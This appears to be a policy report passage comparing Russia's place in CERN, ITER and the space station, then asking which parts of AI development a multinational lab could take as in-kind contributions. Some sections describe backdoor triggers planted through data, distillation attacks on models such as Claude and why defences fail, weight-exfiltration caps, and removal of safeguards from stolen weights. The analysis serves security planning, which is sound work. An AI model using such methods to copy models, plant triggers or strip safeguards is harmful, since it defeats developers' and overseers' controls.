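- A CERN spokesman put the number with Russian institutes at "less than 500", according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Dawn also mentions about 15 Belarusians who had already lost access.
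- Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) gives about 350 Russian scientists.

A CERN spokesperson told Chemistry World that most of the users still at Russian institutes did not live near Geneva, so the decision forced few people to move.

About 100 scientists joined institutes outside Russia to continue their work with CERN, according to Swissinfo. They account for only part of the fall from 1,000. Others may have dropped out once their institutes could no longer send people or money to Geneva.

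The rule worked well for punishing Russian institutions, because it removed them from the experiments without penalising Russians who worked elsewhere. It would protect secrets poorly, since a physicist who moved from Moscow to Italy could still talk to former colleagues, and one who stayed in Moscow still knew everything learned at CERN. CERN could accept this because anyone can read its results.

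### Russian equipment, money and the institute at Dubna

The 2022 suspension of exchanges covered materials and funds as well as people, so CERN or other countries' funding agencies had to take on any detector work that Russian institutes could no longer do. Equipment that Russia had already delivered was easier to keep using. Most of the roughly 76,000 crystals that measure particle energies in the CMS detector came from a Russian factory, and they work without the factory's support.

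CERN treated the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna separately from the Russian institutes. JINR is in Russia, but it is an intergovernmental organisation with its own agreement with CERN. In June 2022 the CERN Council decided only to review this agreement, and Physics Today called JINR the exception to the break with Russia and "the focus of both hope and controversy". CERN still included JINR's users in its user count at the end of 2024, a month after it had cut off the Russian institutes.

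Under the employer rule, a physicist at a Moscow university could therefore lose access while one at JINR in Dubna, also in Russia, kept it. The difference rests on JINR's legal status, which is little evidence of independence from the Russian government. JINR's director, Grigory Trubnikov, accompanied Russia's science minister on a visit to ITER in July 2026.

### Why ITER could not expel Russia

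ITER's agreement, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, has rules for withdrawal but none for expulsion. Under Article 26, any party except the host may give notice to leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, a period that ended in 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A party that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, of the dismantling cost.

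Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, hosts ITER and is therefore the only party that cannot withdraw. The other members cannot amend the agreement without Russia, because an amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the Council and ratification by every party. Ending the agreement early also requires every party's consent.

Russia's consent matters in ordinary business too. The Council must approve the total budget unanimously, and it can reassign a component from one member to another only if the members concerned agree. If ITER wanted a European company to make a part allocated to Russia, Russia could refuse.

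American and European officials have both cited the lack of an expulsion clause to explain why Russia remains in ITER. Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society that in 2022 the United States wound down many research ties with Russia but kept partnerships that binding international agreements required. A White House spokesperson told him that the ITER project had "no provision for expulsion of a member state".

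In May 2025 Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, submitted a written question to the European Commission titled *Russia's involvement in ITER*. She called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would in practice endanger the whole project. Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen replied that a state can leave only by its own choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

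Russian officials make the same legal argument. In TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*, Leonid Khimchenko, deputy director of Russia's ITER agency, contrasted ITER's intergovernmental agreement with the arrangements at CERN.

### Deliveries under sanctions

The largest Russian component shipped to France for ITER after the invasion was a ring-shaped magnet nine metres wide and weighing 200 tonnes. It is the smallest of the six that circle the vessel. It left St Petersburg by ship on 1 November 2022, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022).

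Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* described the magnet as "finally" on its way. The project's exemption did not solve the transport problem, because European ports had closed to Russian-registered ships. In Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022), Leonardo Biagioni, an official from the European agency, said that the transport sanctions would "most likely" cause a delay. A later Science|Business report on a warning from the EU's auditors found that sanctions on transport and shipping had slowed Russian deliveries.

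Anatoly Krasilnikov, the head of ITER Russia, has played down the effect, saying that Russia had found new routes that took a little longer and cost a bit more. He has an interest in presenting Russia as a reliable supplier, but the parts did keep arriving.

The EU's main sanctions on trade with Russia, set out in *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), make exceptions for civil uses of nuclear technology without clearly defining them. An exporter may therefore have to work out whether a part for a fusion experiment qualifies.

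In June 2026, Russia's ITER agency announced that Russian engineers had finished installing three gyrotron sets at Cadarache, according to Life.ru's *Росатом установил три важнейших элемента реактора ИТЭР во Франции* (2026). Gyrotrons heat the plasma with powerful microwave beams. Dexter (2026) reported in *«Искусственное Солнце» получит новый модуль с российскими деталями* that ITER also planned to install a sixth vessel module, with Russian-made ports, by the end of 2026.

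Other parts were still due. On 4 December 2026, Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) carried an interview that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, had given to TASS, the Russian state news agency. He listed parts of the first wall, which faces the plasma, and of the divertor, which takes the greatest heat. Some large components had arrived, while others were on their way or still expected. He said the project would stop if the rest did not come.

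Bécoulet exaggerated when he said that no other member supplies what Russia supplies. He was speaking at a state-backed congress in St Petersburg, where he had reason to praise his hosts. Japan and Europe also make gyrotrons for ITER, and Europe is responsible for the other five ring magnets. Other members could probably replace much of Russia's share, given years and money, but they would need Russia's agreement to change the allocation.

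### Russian staff and money at ITER

Russians' share of ITER's staff has grown since the invasion, from 7.2% at the end of 2022 to 7.9% a year later, according to ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2023*. By the end of 2025 it was 9.4%, or 103 of 1,092 people, according to the *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026). Russians were then the largest national group outside Europe, ahead of Chinese staff, with 100, and Americans, with 42. Russia's share of the posts was close to its 9.1% share of the construction cost.

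ITER also hosts "project associates", who work there under agreements with their home institutes. There were eight from Russia at the end of 2022 and 16 at the end of 2025. Most of the 103 staff would have passed CERN's rule because they work directly for the ITER Organization, which is not a Russian employer. The 16 associates would have failed it if their home institutes were in Russia.

These figures show who works at ITER but not which documents they can open. Under Article 20, a government could still restrict a Russian engineer's access to its designs without changing the staff count.

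Relations between Russians and their colleagues at ITER seem to have survived. Rosatom Newsletter's *ITER and Beyond* reported no marked change in the team's attitude towards Russians, and an assurance in early March 2022 that ITER would deal at once with any signs of disrespect. Rosatom is the state company that supplies Russia's parts, so its newsletter was unlikely to publish complaints. Better evidence is that Russians accounted for only about 2% of the people who left ITER in 2023.

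Russia also continued to pay into ITER's budget, contributing €24.8 million in 2024, slightly more than Japan, and €475 million in total by then, according to ITER Organization (2025). The CERN Council had stopped all exchanges of funds with Russia in 2022.

ITER then added new ties that its treaty did not require. On 4 June 2026 Director-General Pietro Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, the Russian laboratory that built the first tokamak. The agreement covers exchanges of scientific information, joint research and the training of young engineers (ITER Organization, *ITER signs agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute*, 2026). Six weeks later Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, brought a 20-person delegation to Cadarache (ITER Organization, *ITER Director-General*, 2026).

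Critics see Russia's continued role in ITER as a gap in Europe's sanctions. *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian newspaper European Pravda, argues that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts. The members had allocated those parts long before the war, but the growth in staff and the Kurchatov agreement support the broader complaint. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes a dilemma for Brussels, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but relies on Russian expertise and technology.

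### Joint crews on the space station

NASA and Roscosmos kept flying together throughout the war. In July 2022 they agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft. Frank Rubio, an American, flew on a Russian Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina, a Russian, flew on an American Crew Dragon in October. Later crews did the same. With mixed crews, if a fault grounded one country's spacecraft, the other's could still bring up people trained to run each side of the station. Neither agency had to share how it built its spacecraft, because crews only need to know how to operate them.

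Russia's statements about leaving the International Space Station were less consistent. Also in July 2022, the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave after 2024. In April 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028, while the other partners had agreed to 2030. The July 2026 agreement aligned Russia's date with theirs. The air leak in the Russian Zvezda module has not ended the partnership.

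A state can withdraw from the space station agreement by giving a year's written notice. The partners should then try to agree on terms that let the programme continue. Like ITER's agreement, the station's has no procedure for expelling a partner.

A separation would also be hard in practice. Russian thrusters provide much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar arrays supply most of its power. American cargo ships have also raised the station's orbit, so NASA depends on Russia less than it did in 2022, but it cannot replace a whole module in the station's last years.

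### Law, dependence and replacement

| | CERN | ITER | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's position before the war | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Full member | Full partner |
| Power of the others to remove it | Could let the agreement expire | None | None |
| Russia's own right to leave | Could let the agreement expire | Yes, but it still owes its share of construction | Yes, with a year's notice |
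| Main dependence on Russia | Scientists, money and detector work | Parts still to be delivered | Modules and thrusters in orbit |
| Position in late 2026 | Ties with Russian institutes ended, JINR treated separately | Full member | Joint operation planned through 2030 |

It is hard to say whether legal terms or physical dependence mattered more, because the two coincided in all three projects. CERN had an easy legal exit and could run its collider without Russian institutes. ITER and the station had no easy legal exit and depended physically on Russia.

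The CERN Council had decided only to review its link with JINR, which kept its place when the Russian institutes lost theirs. CERN could have ended that link too, so the break with the Russian institutes depended on the member states' political judgement as well as on being able to leave. Russia is still a member of ITER because of the treaty, but the treaty did not require Barabaschi to sign the Kurchatov agreement. He more likely signed it because the project needed Russian parts and expertise and because he supported cooperation.

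A member has less leverage once it has delivered its parts, as with the crystals in the CMS detector. Russia will lose some of its leverage over ITER when its last components arrive, although its engineers may still be the best people to repair them. Russia will keep its vote and its protection from expulsion for as long as the agreement lasts, which is initially 35 years.

### What Russia keeps

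None of the three projects can take back what Russian scientists and companies have learned. Under Article 19(6) of the space station agreement, in JAXA's copy, a state that withdraws must still protect data and goods already transferred, unless a withdrawal agreement says otherwise. If Russia left, NASA would have to rely on Russia's word, as it did over the radiation-hardened parts sent in 1997, but without a continuing partnership to encourage honesty.

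At ITER, Article 9.2 of the annex keeps licences in force after a withdrawal. This prevents members from revoking licences during a dispute, but it also means they cannot take back an invention licensed to a state that has become hostile.

The ban on military use applies less clearly to a state that has left. Article 20 binds "Members", and Russia would no longer be one. Article 26 preserves obligations created before withdrawal, so the ban probably still covers technology that Russia had already received. The agreement explicitly requires France to continue observing Article 20 when it takes over the reactor to dismantle it.

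Neither set of rules applies to industrial experience. Russia built a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year for ITER, according to Harici, and it would keep the plant and its trained workers if it left the project. At CERN, physicists at Russian institutes can still read every published result, but they no longer help produce new ones or have the daily contact through which they learned how the machines work.

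## Which parts of AI development could be supplied in kind

ITER's members could divide the work of building the reactor because most of its parts met three conditions. A member could finish the part at home and ship it. ITER could test the part without knowing how the factory had made it. The other members could not learn how to make the part just by having it. An AI laboratory run by several states could copy this arrangement only for parts that meet the same conditions.

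Members could contribute eight main parts of AI development. The inputs are chips, data sets, and data centres with their power supply. Training methods are the algorithms, recipes and data preparation that turn these inputs into a model, and a training run is the computing that applies those methods. The run produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Evaluations test what the model can do and how it behaves, and safeguards are meant to stop people from using it for harm.

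| Part | Can a member deliver it finished? | Can others check it without knowing the maker's process? | Can others copy it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre and power | Yes, but it stays in the member's country | Yes for capacity, less so for hidden surveillance | No |
| Chips | Yes | Yes for speed, less so for hidden functions | Hardly, without a chip factory |
| Data set | Yes | Partly | Yes |
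| Training method | No, because the people who use it must read it | Only by using it | Yes, by reading it |
| Training run | Yes, as a trained model | Partly | The model, yes |
| Model weights | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluation | Yes, as a score | Partly, by comparing it with other tests | Yes, if others see the questions |
| Safeguard | Sometimes, as a separate filter | Partly, by trying to defeat it | Yes, if others receive the filter itself |

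### Data centres and chips

Data centres are the part of AI development most like ITER's magnets, and they are expensive enough to make up a large share of a member's contribution. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for the leading AI computing cluster cost about $3 billion in 2025 and will cost nearly $21 billion in 2028. The other members could check a data centre by running an agreed program on it and measuring its speed and power use. They would learn almost nothing about making the chips, because that know-how stays in the chip factories.

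A data centre, unlike a magnet, stays in the country that supplies it, on that country's electricity grid and under its laws. Russia's leverage over ITER shrinks with each part it delivers, but the host of a data centre could switch it off years after the other members had accepted it. The host might also look at what the others run there. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign host could tamper with a model's behaviour, and that data and algorithms on its machines have no security guarantees.

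Members could avoid the host's control by shipping chips to a shared site, as ITER's members ship parts to Cadarache, but a speed test would not reveal a hidden function added to a chip. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend an independent check of the hardware supply chain for any developer that wants to keep its methods secret from leading intelligence agencies. Most of the suitable chips come from American companies, so a European or Asian member that supplied them might also have to pass on American export conditions.

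### Data sets

A member can easily deliver a data set but cannot control it afterwards. Each recipient can copy it and train other models on it, and the supplier would struggle to prove it. Such data can be valuable. Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that finding or creating effective training data is a major part of cutting-edge AI work. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the most expensive data come from experts who label and annotate examples.

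Recipients can also learn from a finished data set how its maker chose and cleaned the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include new ways of cleaning and selecting data among the methods a developer may want to protect. The supplier can at least remove details that the model does not need. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a paper by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues from the defence company Thales, gives the example of military data that reveal a sensor's specifications or the place and time of a mission.

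Checking a data set is harder than checking a magnet, because a hostile supplier can plant examples that teach the model a hidden response. The model then behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Addad and colleagues describe ways to detect triggers but think the most effective defence is to secure the data supply from the outset. That requires the recipient to know where the data came from and who handled them, which a supplier might want to keep secret.

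### Training runs and model weights

A member could carry out a whole training run at home and deliver the trained model. In a version that Addad and colleagues favour, partners share a base model trained on public or anonymised data, and each country then adapts its own copy with private data. The supplier does not have to share its training recipe, but it hands over the weights, which recipients can copy as often as they like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

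Members could instead keep the weights at one site and let nobody take a copy. The size of the weights then helps to protect them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte (8 trillion bits), so sending them out over a link capped at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second would take about 93 days. A 100-kilobyte note describing a training method would take less than a second to send, and even a long program would take only moments.

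| What leaves the site | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 50,000 lines of training code at 40 characters each | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 0.016 seconds |
| A note describing a method | 100 kilobytes | 0.8 seconds | 0.0008 seconds |

The American AI company Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggests that someone is copying the weights. The cap makes a transfer last weeks, which gives security staff time to notice it, but it does not make theft impossible. A thief who compressed each weight to half a byte would need only 46 days, and an insider might carry the weights out on a drive.

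A cap this tight also restricts legitimate use. One megabit a second is 125,000 characters of plain text a second, enough to serve only 500 people at once if each receives 250 characters a second. The cap would suit a site that only trains models, but a site that also served the public would need a much faster link.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. In a joint laboratory, attackers could include the intelligence services of members whose citizens work there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights in a few physical locations with security that another party can verify, and warns that protection against the strongest states could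 take many years to build.

### Why a training method is different

A training method can be compact, unlike the skill of baking a niobium-tin coil. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. The experts said that some of the most important AI techniques could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The RAND researchers concluded that valuable methods have no natural "size defense". Some methods are long and intricate, which makes them harder to steal, but the engineers who run the training still need to read the code.

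The other members can test a training method only by training a model with it and seeing whether the result improves, so they have the method before they know whether it works. ITER could measure the current in a piece of superconducting wire without learning how the factory had drawn it, but a training recipe is a set of instructions for the process.

A stolen method is useless without computing power, data and engineers, which protects a laboratory against small thieves. It gives little protection against member governments, because one that can contribute a large data centre probably has the means to use what it learns. A method can also stay useful longer than any one model, because whoever obtains it can apply it to several generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according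 to estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that pace, a developer using year-old methods would need nearly three times as much computing power as one using current methods.

Licensing would not help much. ITER's rules give every member a licence to inventions made on the project, and a patent holder can look for infringement in a competitor's product. But AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and outsiders may be unable to tell when a company uses a secret method inside its own data centre.

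### Running a secret step in a sealed facility

A member could try to keep a method to itself by using it only in its own secure building and returning the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Someone on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. Without controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

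In the protected version, a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the recipe. The summary goes to SUMMIT through a logged channel, and a monitoring system raises an alert because this is the first transfer between the two teams. With stronger protection, two people must approve the transfer, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and each copy carries a unique mark that would identify the source of a leak. In the strictest version, the teams work in separate buildings and Dr Chen doesn't know who works for ALPINE.

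The summary still leaks some information, but an attacker who broke into all of SUMMIT's computers would not get the recipe. A similar arrangement could work between countries when a summary is enough. For example, a member that knew which kinds of data to buy could tell the others without explaining why.

The arrangement works less well when the secret step changes the model. Suppose one member has trained a base model and another has a secret method for improving its reasoning. The second member can keep the method in its own building only if it receives the weights. It then has a copy of the joint model and can learn whatever the weights show about the first member's techniques. Sending the weights over the capped link would take 93 days, so the laboratory would have to open a faster connection or have guards carry drives between the sites. When the improved weights come back, the first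 member can compare them with the originals and study how the model's behaviour has changed.

#### Training together without pooling data

Federated learning is another way to keep data at home. Each participant trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. Abecassis and colleagues cite a French-British project, run by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, as evidence that countries can already pool computing power this way. But every participant has the model and knows its design, so the technique protects a member's data but does little to protect its methods or the joint weights.

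Both the changes and the finished model can reveal sensitive information about the data. Addad and colleagues list attacks that reconstruct training examples, detect whether a particular record was in the training data, or infer general features of the data set. In 2023, a Thales team reconstructed confidential training data in a challenge run for the French defence ministry's procurement agency. Participants in the training can add random noise to hide individual records, but this may make the model worse.

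Split learning divides the model between participants, who exchange only the intermediate results where their sections meet. This suits in-kind contributions better because a member need not hand over its own section, but it requires constant communication. Federated learning has a similar problem at large scale, since an uncompressed update to a trillion-weight model is about as big as the model itself. Sending one over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes, and training can require many such transfers. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrating computing power will still bring some performance advantage.

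### Hardware that hides what it is running

Confidential computing is meant to let a member run a program on another member's machine without the machine's owner seeing the program. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system cannot read. In a joint laboratory, the member with the secret reasoning method could encrypt it and send it to the site that held the weights. The method and the weights would be combined inside the sealed area, and neither member would see the other's contribution.

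Addad and colleagues consider these environments practical but list two weaknesses. An attacker can sometimes infer what is happening inside from signs such as timing or power use (a side-channel attack), and the user depends on the hardware maker. The three products they name come from Intel, AMD and Arm, so a Chinese member might doubt that the sealed area was closed to the American government. Thales sells secure AI systems to armed forces, which gives the company an interest in presenting such problems as manageable.

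Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them, would remove the need to trust the processor. Addad and colleagues say it still needs so much computing that it suits only smaller and simpler models. They give no slowdown figures for this method or for sealed processors, so their paper does not show whether sealed processors would be fast enough for a very large training run.

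*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware that would hold model weights and enforce limits on their use. It suggests that several countries could use such hardware to verify promises about who has access to a model. This would work better for weights than for secret methods. The members could agree on what the hardware should do with the weights and inspect its program, but they could not inspect a secret method without learning it. If the hardware ran a secret method, they could confirm that the program had not changed but would not know what it did.

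### Components that others can query but not copy

A member could also keep a component on its own machines and let the others query it. They would receive answers, while the weights and the training recipe stayed with the supplier. AI companies already sell access to their models this way, and their experience shows how much information can still leak.

The main leak is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but competitors can also distil them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*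 (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models. The agencies said this had cut the time and cost of developing the companies' own models.

Query access can reveal more than how a model behaves. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a series of attacks since 2016 in which researchers copied simple models with a moderate number of queries, then copied language classifiers, and in 2024 recovered part of the weights of commercial language models. Outsiders can learn more when each answer contains more, though this is only one factor. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon et al., 2026), companies may forfeit intellectual property when they return reasoning, word probabilities or detailed text.

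#### How well the defences work

Companies commonly show users a summary of a model's step-by-step reasoning and hide the full version. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents others from copying the model's abilities. They had a weak model reconstruct the missing steps from the summaries and final answers. They then trained another model on these reconstructions, followed by reinforcement learning, which strengthens a model's successful attempts at problems. The copying model improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. The attack also worked with data from versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

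The three American agencies recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Javaheri and colleagues tested a well-known technique for doing this on a very small copying model. Alterations that cut the original model's performance by 10% or 30% held the copy back at first, but reinforcement learning then closed almost all of the gap. Only alterations that cut the original's performance by 86% did lasting damage to the copy, and they left the answers of little use to anyone.

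These experiments used small copying models and mathematics problems, so they do not show how closely a rival could match a leading model. Earlier studies may still have overestimated the defences, because they measured the copy's performance before any further training. Libon and colleagues add that researchers had tested defences only against a simple attacker who asked each question once and trained a model on the answers.

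Companies can also limit how much data copiers collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that suggests new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The figures do not show how good the copiers' models became. Copiers can also buy other users' conversations, which is harder to stop than direct attacks, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

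#### Members as customers

A joint laboratory would know who its users were, so a member could not hide behind thousands of false accounts. But the supplier could not simply ban a partner that had a right to use the component, and heavy use would look normal. The accounts that Anthropic identified averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, while a joint laboratory might need millions of grades from a model that a member supplied to grade other models' answers during training. Somebody could use each graded answer to train a copy of the grader.

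The supplier could reduce the leak by returning only a pass or a fail. The laboratory would then learn less from each answer, so training would probably take more attempts. A member could still use this arrangement for a component that the others needed only occasionally, such as a final check before release.

### Hidden tests and separate safeguards

Evaluations look easier to contribute, because a member can deliver a score and keep the questions. ITER did something similar when reference laboratories tested wire from each factory. A nuclear-armed member could check whether a model gave away weapons information without showing its partners which information it was looking for. But the questions and the model have to meet somewhere:

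- If the member sends its questions to the laboratory, staff there can record them and train the next model to pass.
- If the member queries the model from its own building, the questions still arrive on the laboratory's computers.
- If the laboratory sends the weights to the member, the member can copy the model.
- If both go into a sealed processor, each side depends on the hardware maker and on the absence of side channels.

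Scores also reveal a little about the hidden questions, because a developer who can submit a model many times learns which changes raise the score. The member supplying the test could limit the number of attempts and replace questions after use. The other members would have to trust the test, since they could not check whether its questions were sensible or its marking fair. They could give the same model to a second member with its own hidden questions and look for large differences between the scores, much as CERN's measurements exposed one ITER wire maker's faulty samples.

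A member could supply safeguards that are separate filters for screening requests and answers. Other safeguards are part of the model. According to *AI Security Priorities*, many limits on content and use are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, and a thief who had the weights could remove the limits. No member could deliver these safeguards as finished parts, because the people training the model have to build them in.

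A separate filter is also worth protecting, because anyone with a copy could practise evading it in private. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends securing such filters along with the model's design and every stage of its training. But a supplier that kept the filter on its own machines would see every request from the other members' users.

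### The cost in speed

Dr Chen's question takes one message in a company with no controls. Under the strictest rules, it passes through administrators cleared to know about the request but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers then write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a drive to a handover point. The Pentagon's reviews of spacecraft data can take up to ten business days, which suggests how long such steps could last when a government is involved. If algorithms kept improving at their 2012 to 2023 rate, a laboratory six months behind would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as one that had kept up.

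Researchers also lose the chance to combine ideas if they are barred from working on more than one of the most sensitive subjects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found this restriction especially difficult, because AI researchers often need to draw on several. Their stricter levels also rule out AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. At the highest level, staff could not work on protected methods from home and might have to live on site. RAND would also allow access only to cleared staff from a single country, a rule that a joint laboratory could not apply to methods its members shared.

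The experts largely agreed that strong security was necessary against the most capable states and would be costly. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption for a particular organisation. Basic measures cost little, and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it protects against ordinary attackers. These measures would be worth adopting in any joint laboratory, but they would not stop a member's intelligence service from recruiting someone on one of those teams.

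### The cost in safety checking

Secrecy about training makes it harder to find out whether a model is safe. Tests show how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, so they may miss a hidden trigger, just as leak tests at ITER did not reveal the acid in the thermal shield until cracks had gone through the pipes. An investigator who suspected a trigger would want to examine the training data and the steps that changed the model. If a member had run one of those steps in its own facility, the investigator would need that member's permission.

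Some protections against copying also hide evidence from safety staff. Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning keeps rivals from training on the full version, which is what they would most want, but the summary may leave out a sentence that would have worried a reviewer. The laboratory could give reviewers the full reasoning and everyone else the summary, if all members trusted the reviewers.

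Strict separation is meant to let as few people as possible know all the methods, so it also leaves few people able to review the whole training process. Members could let a small joint team into every sealed facility, as ITER lets its inspectors attend selected operations in suppliers' factories. But an inspector who reads a short training recipe can remember it and take it home, whereas an inspector can watch a welder without learning to make the weld.

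## Staff access and export law in a multinational AI lab

Engineers have to read a training method to use it, so a lab run by several states could not protect its methods by assembling parts finished separately. American and French engineers, for example, would eventually have to work on the same code, and export law would have to permit it. The published plans for joint labs cover membership and money at length, but most cover staff access much more briefly.

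### Proposals for a joint lab

The 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing but cannot sustain a leading AI programme alone. The definition leaves out the United States and China. The partners would build a few core sites, fewer than one per member, so that researchers could work side by side. Any agreement would have to protect the intellectual property that members bring and provide for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets. ITER's annex makes a similar distinction between the two. The blueprint does not explain who would vet staff or decide which of them could see secrets.

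Researchers recruited under the blueprint could bring other people's secrets with them. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and hope to "call home" many of them. A French researcher who left an American company for the partnership would know that company's unpublished methods. The company could sue over trade secrets, and the US government might want to control what she took with her.

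In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, describes a "CERN for AI" that the United States would ideally lead from the start. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) would join early, along with countries that matter to the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the members would soon have to address the question of China. They would first secure their chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then pool their methods for making models more capable.

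Brundage suggests dividing algorithmic secrets among teams to limit the "blast radius" of a leaker or defector. He would only pilot this, because too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He also wants clear rules on who may know what and who may change a model's behaviour. The US National Security Agency might test the defences regularly, though he admits that close government involvement could lead to capture by the security services.

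*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the clearest answer on staff. It describes a joint project whose computing clusters would be in the United States, with American security agencies running its physical, cyber and personnel security. The model is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme in which allies have limited access and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. Vetting would be simple with one government in charge, but the allies would have little protection if that government changed its mind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two rivals jointly back one lab.

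The British think tank Chatham House discusses a body that would study the safety of other developers' models instead of building its own. Companies would have to give it privileged access to their models and training data. Some tests might require copying a model, which could spread it before testing was finished. Research into how models work internally may carry less risk, because it may not need the newest models.

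*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, takes biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for operating procedures and decisions. The comparison fits model weights better than training methods. An AI lab could confine its weights much as these laboratories confine a virus behind airlocks, but its engineers would still remember the training methods when they left the building.

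*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the protection of algorithmic secrets as an open research question. Its list of legal precedents includes classified information, the US Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone produces it. Each of these is a tool of a single state, so a joint lab would have to decide which state's classification rules to follow or create its own.

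### Doubts about CERN as a model

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring countries with shared values, at a time when governments were unusually willing to create international bodies. They gave it a narrow scientific purpose and excluded military work. Several members later closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and people to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do this for AI, since South Korea, France and the United States all plan to lead the field.

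He adds that even allies restrict each other's scientists. Citing a Carnegie Endowment analysis, he writes that US law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive US-sponsored research. Exchanging sensitive information would also require Japan to change many of its laws to meet American standards.

Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts assess existing research and agree on a report. Such a panel would need far less money and no secret methods, but it would be poorly informed about companies that publish little. He was also writing about an organisation for studying AI risks with members from all over the world, so the blueprint's smaller group would avoid some of the difficulties he describes. Governments would still be reluctant to hand over what they value most.

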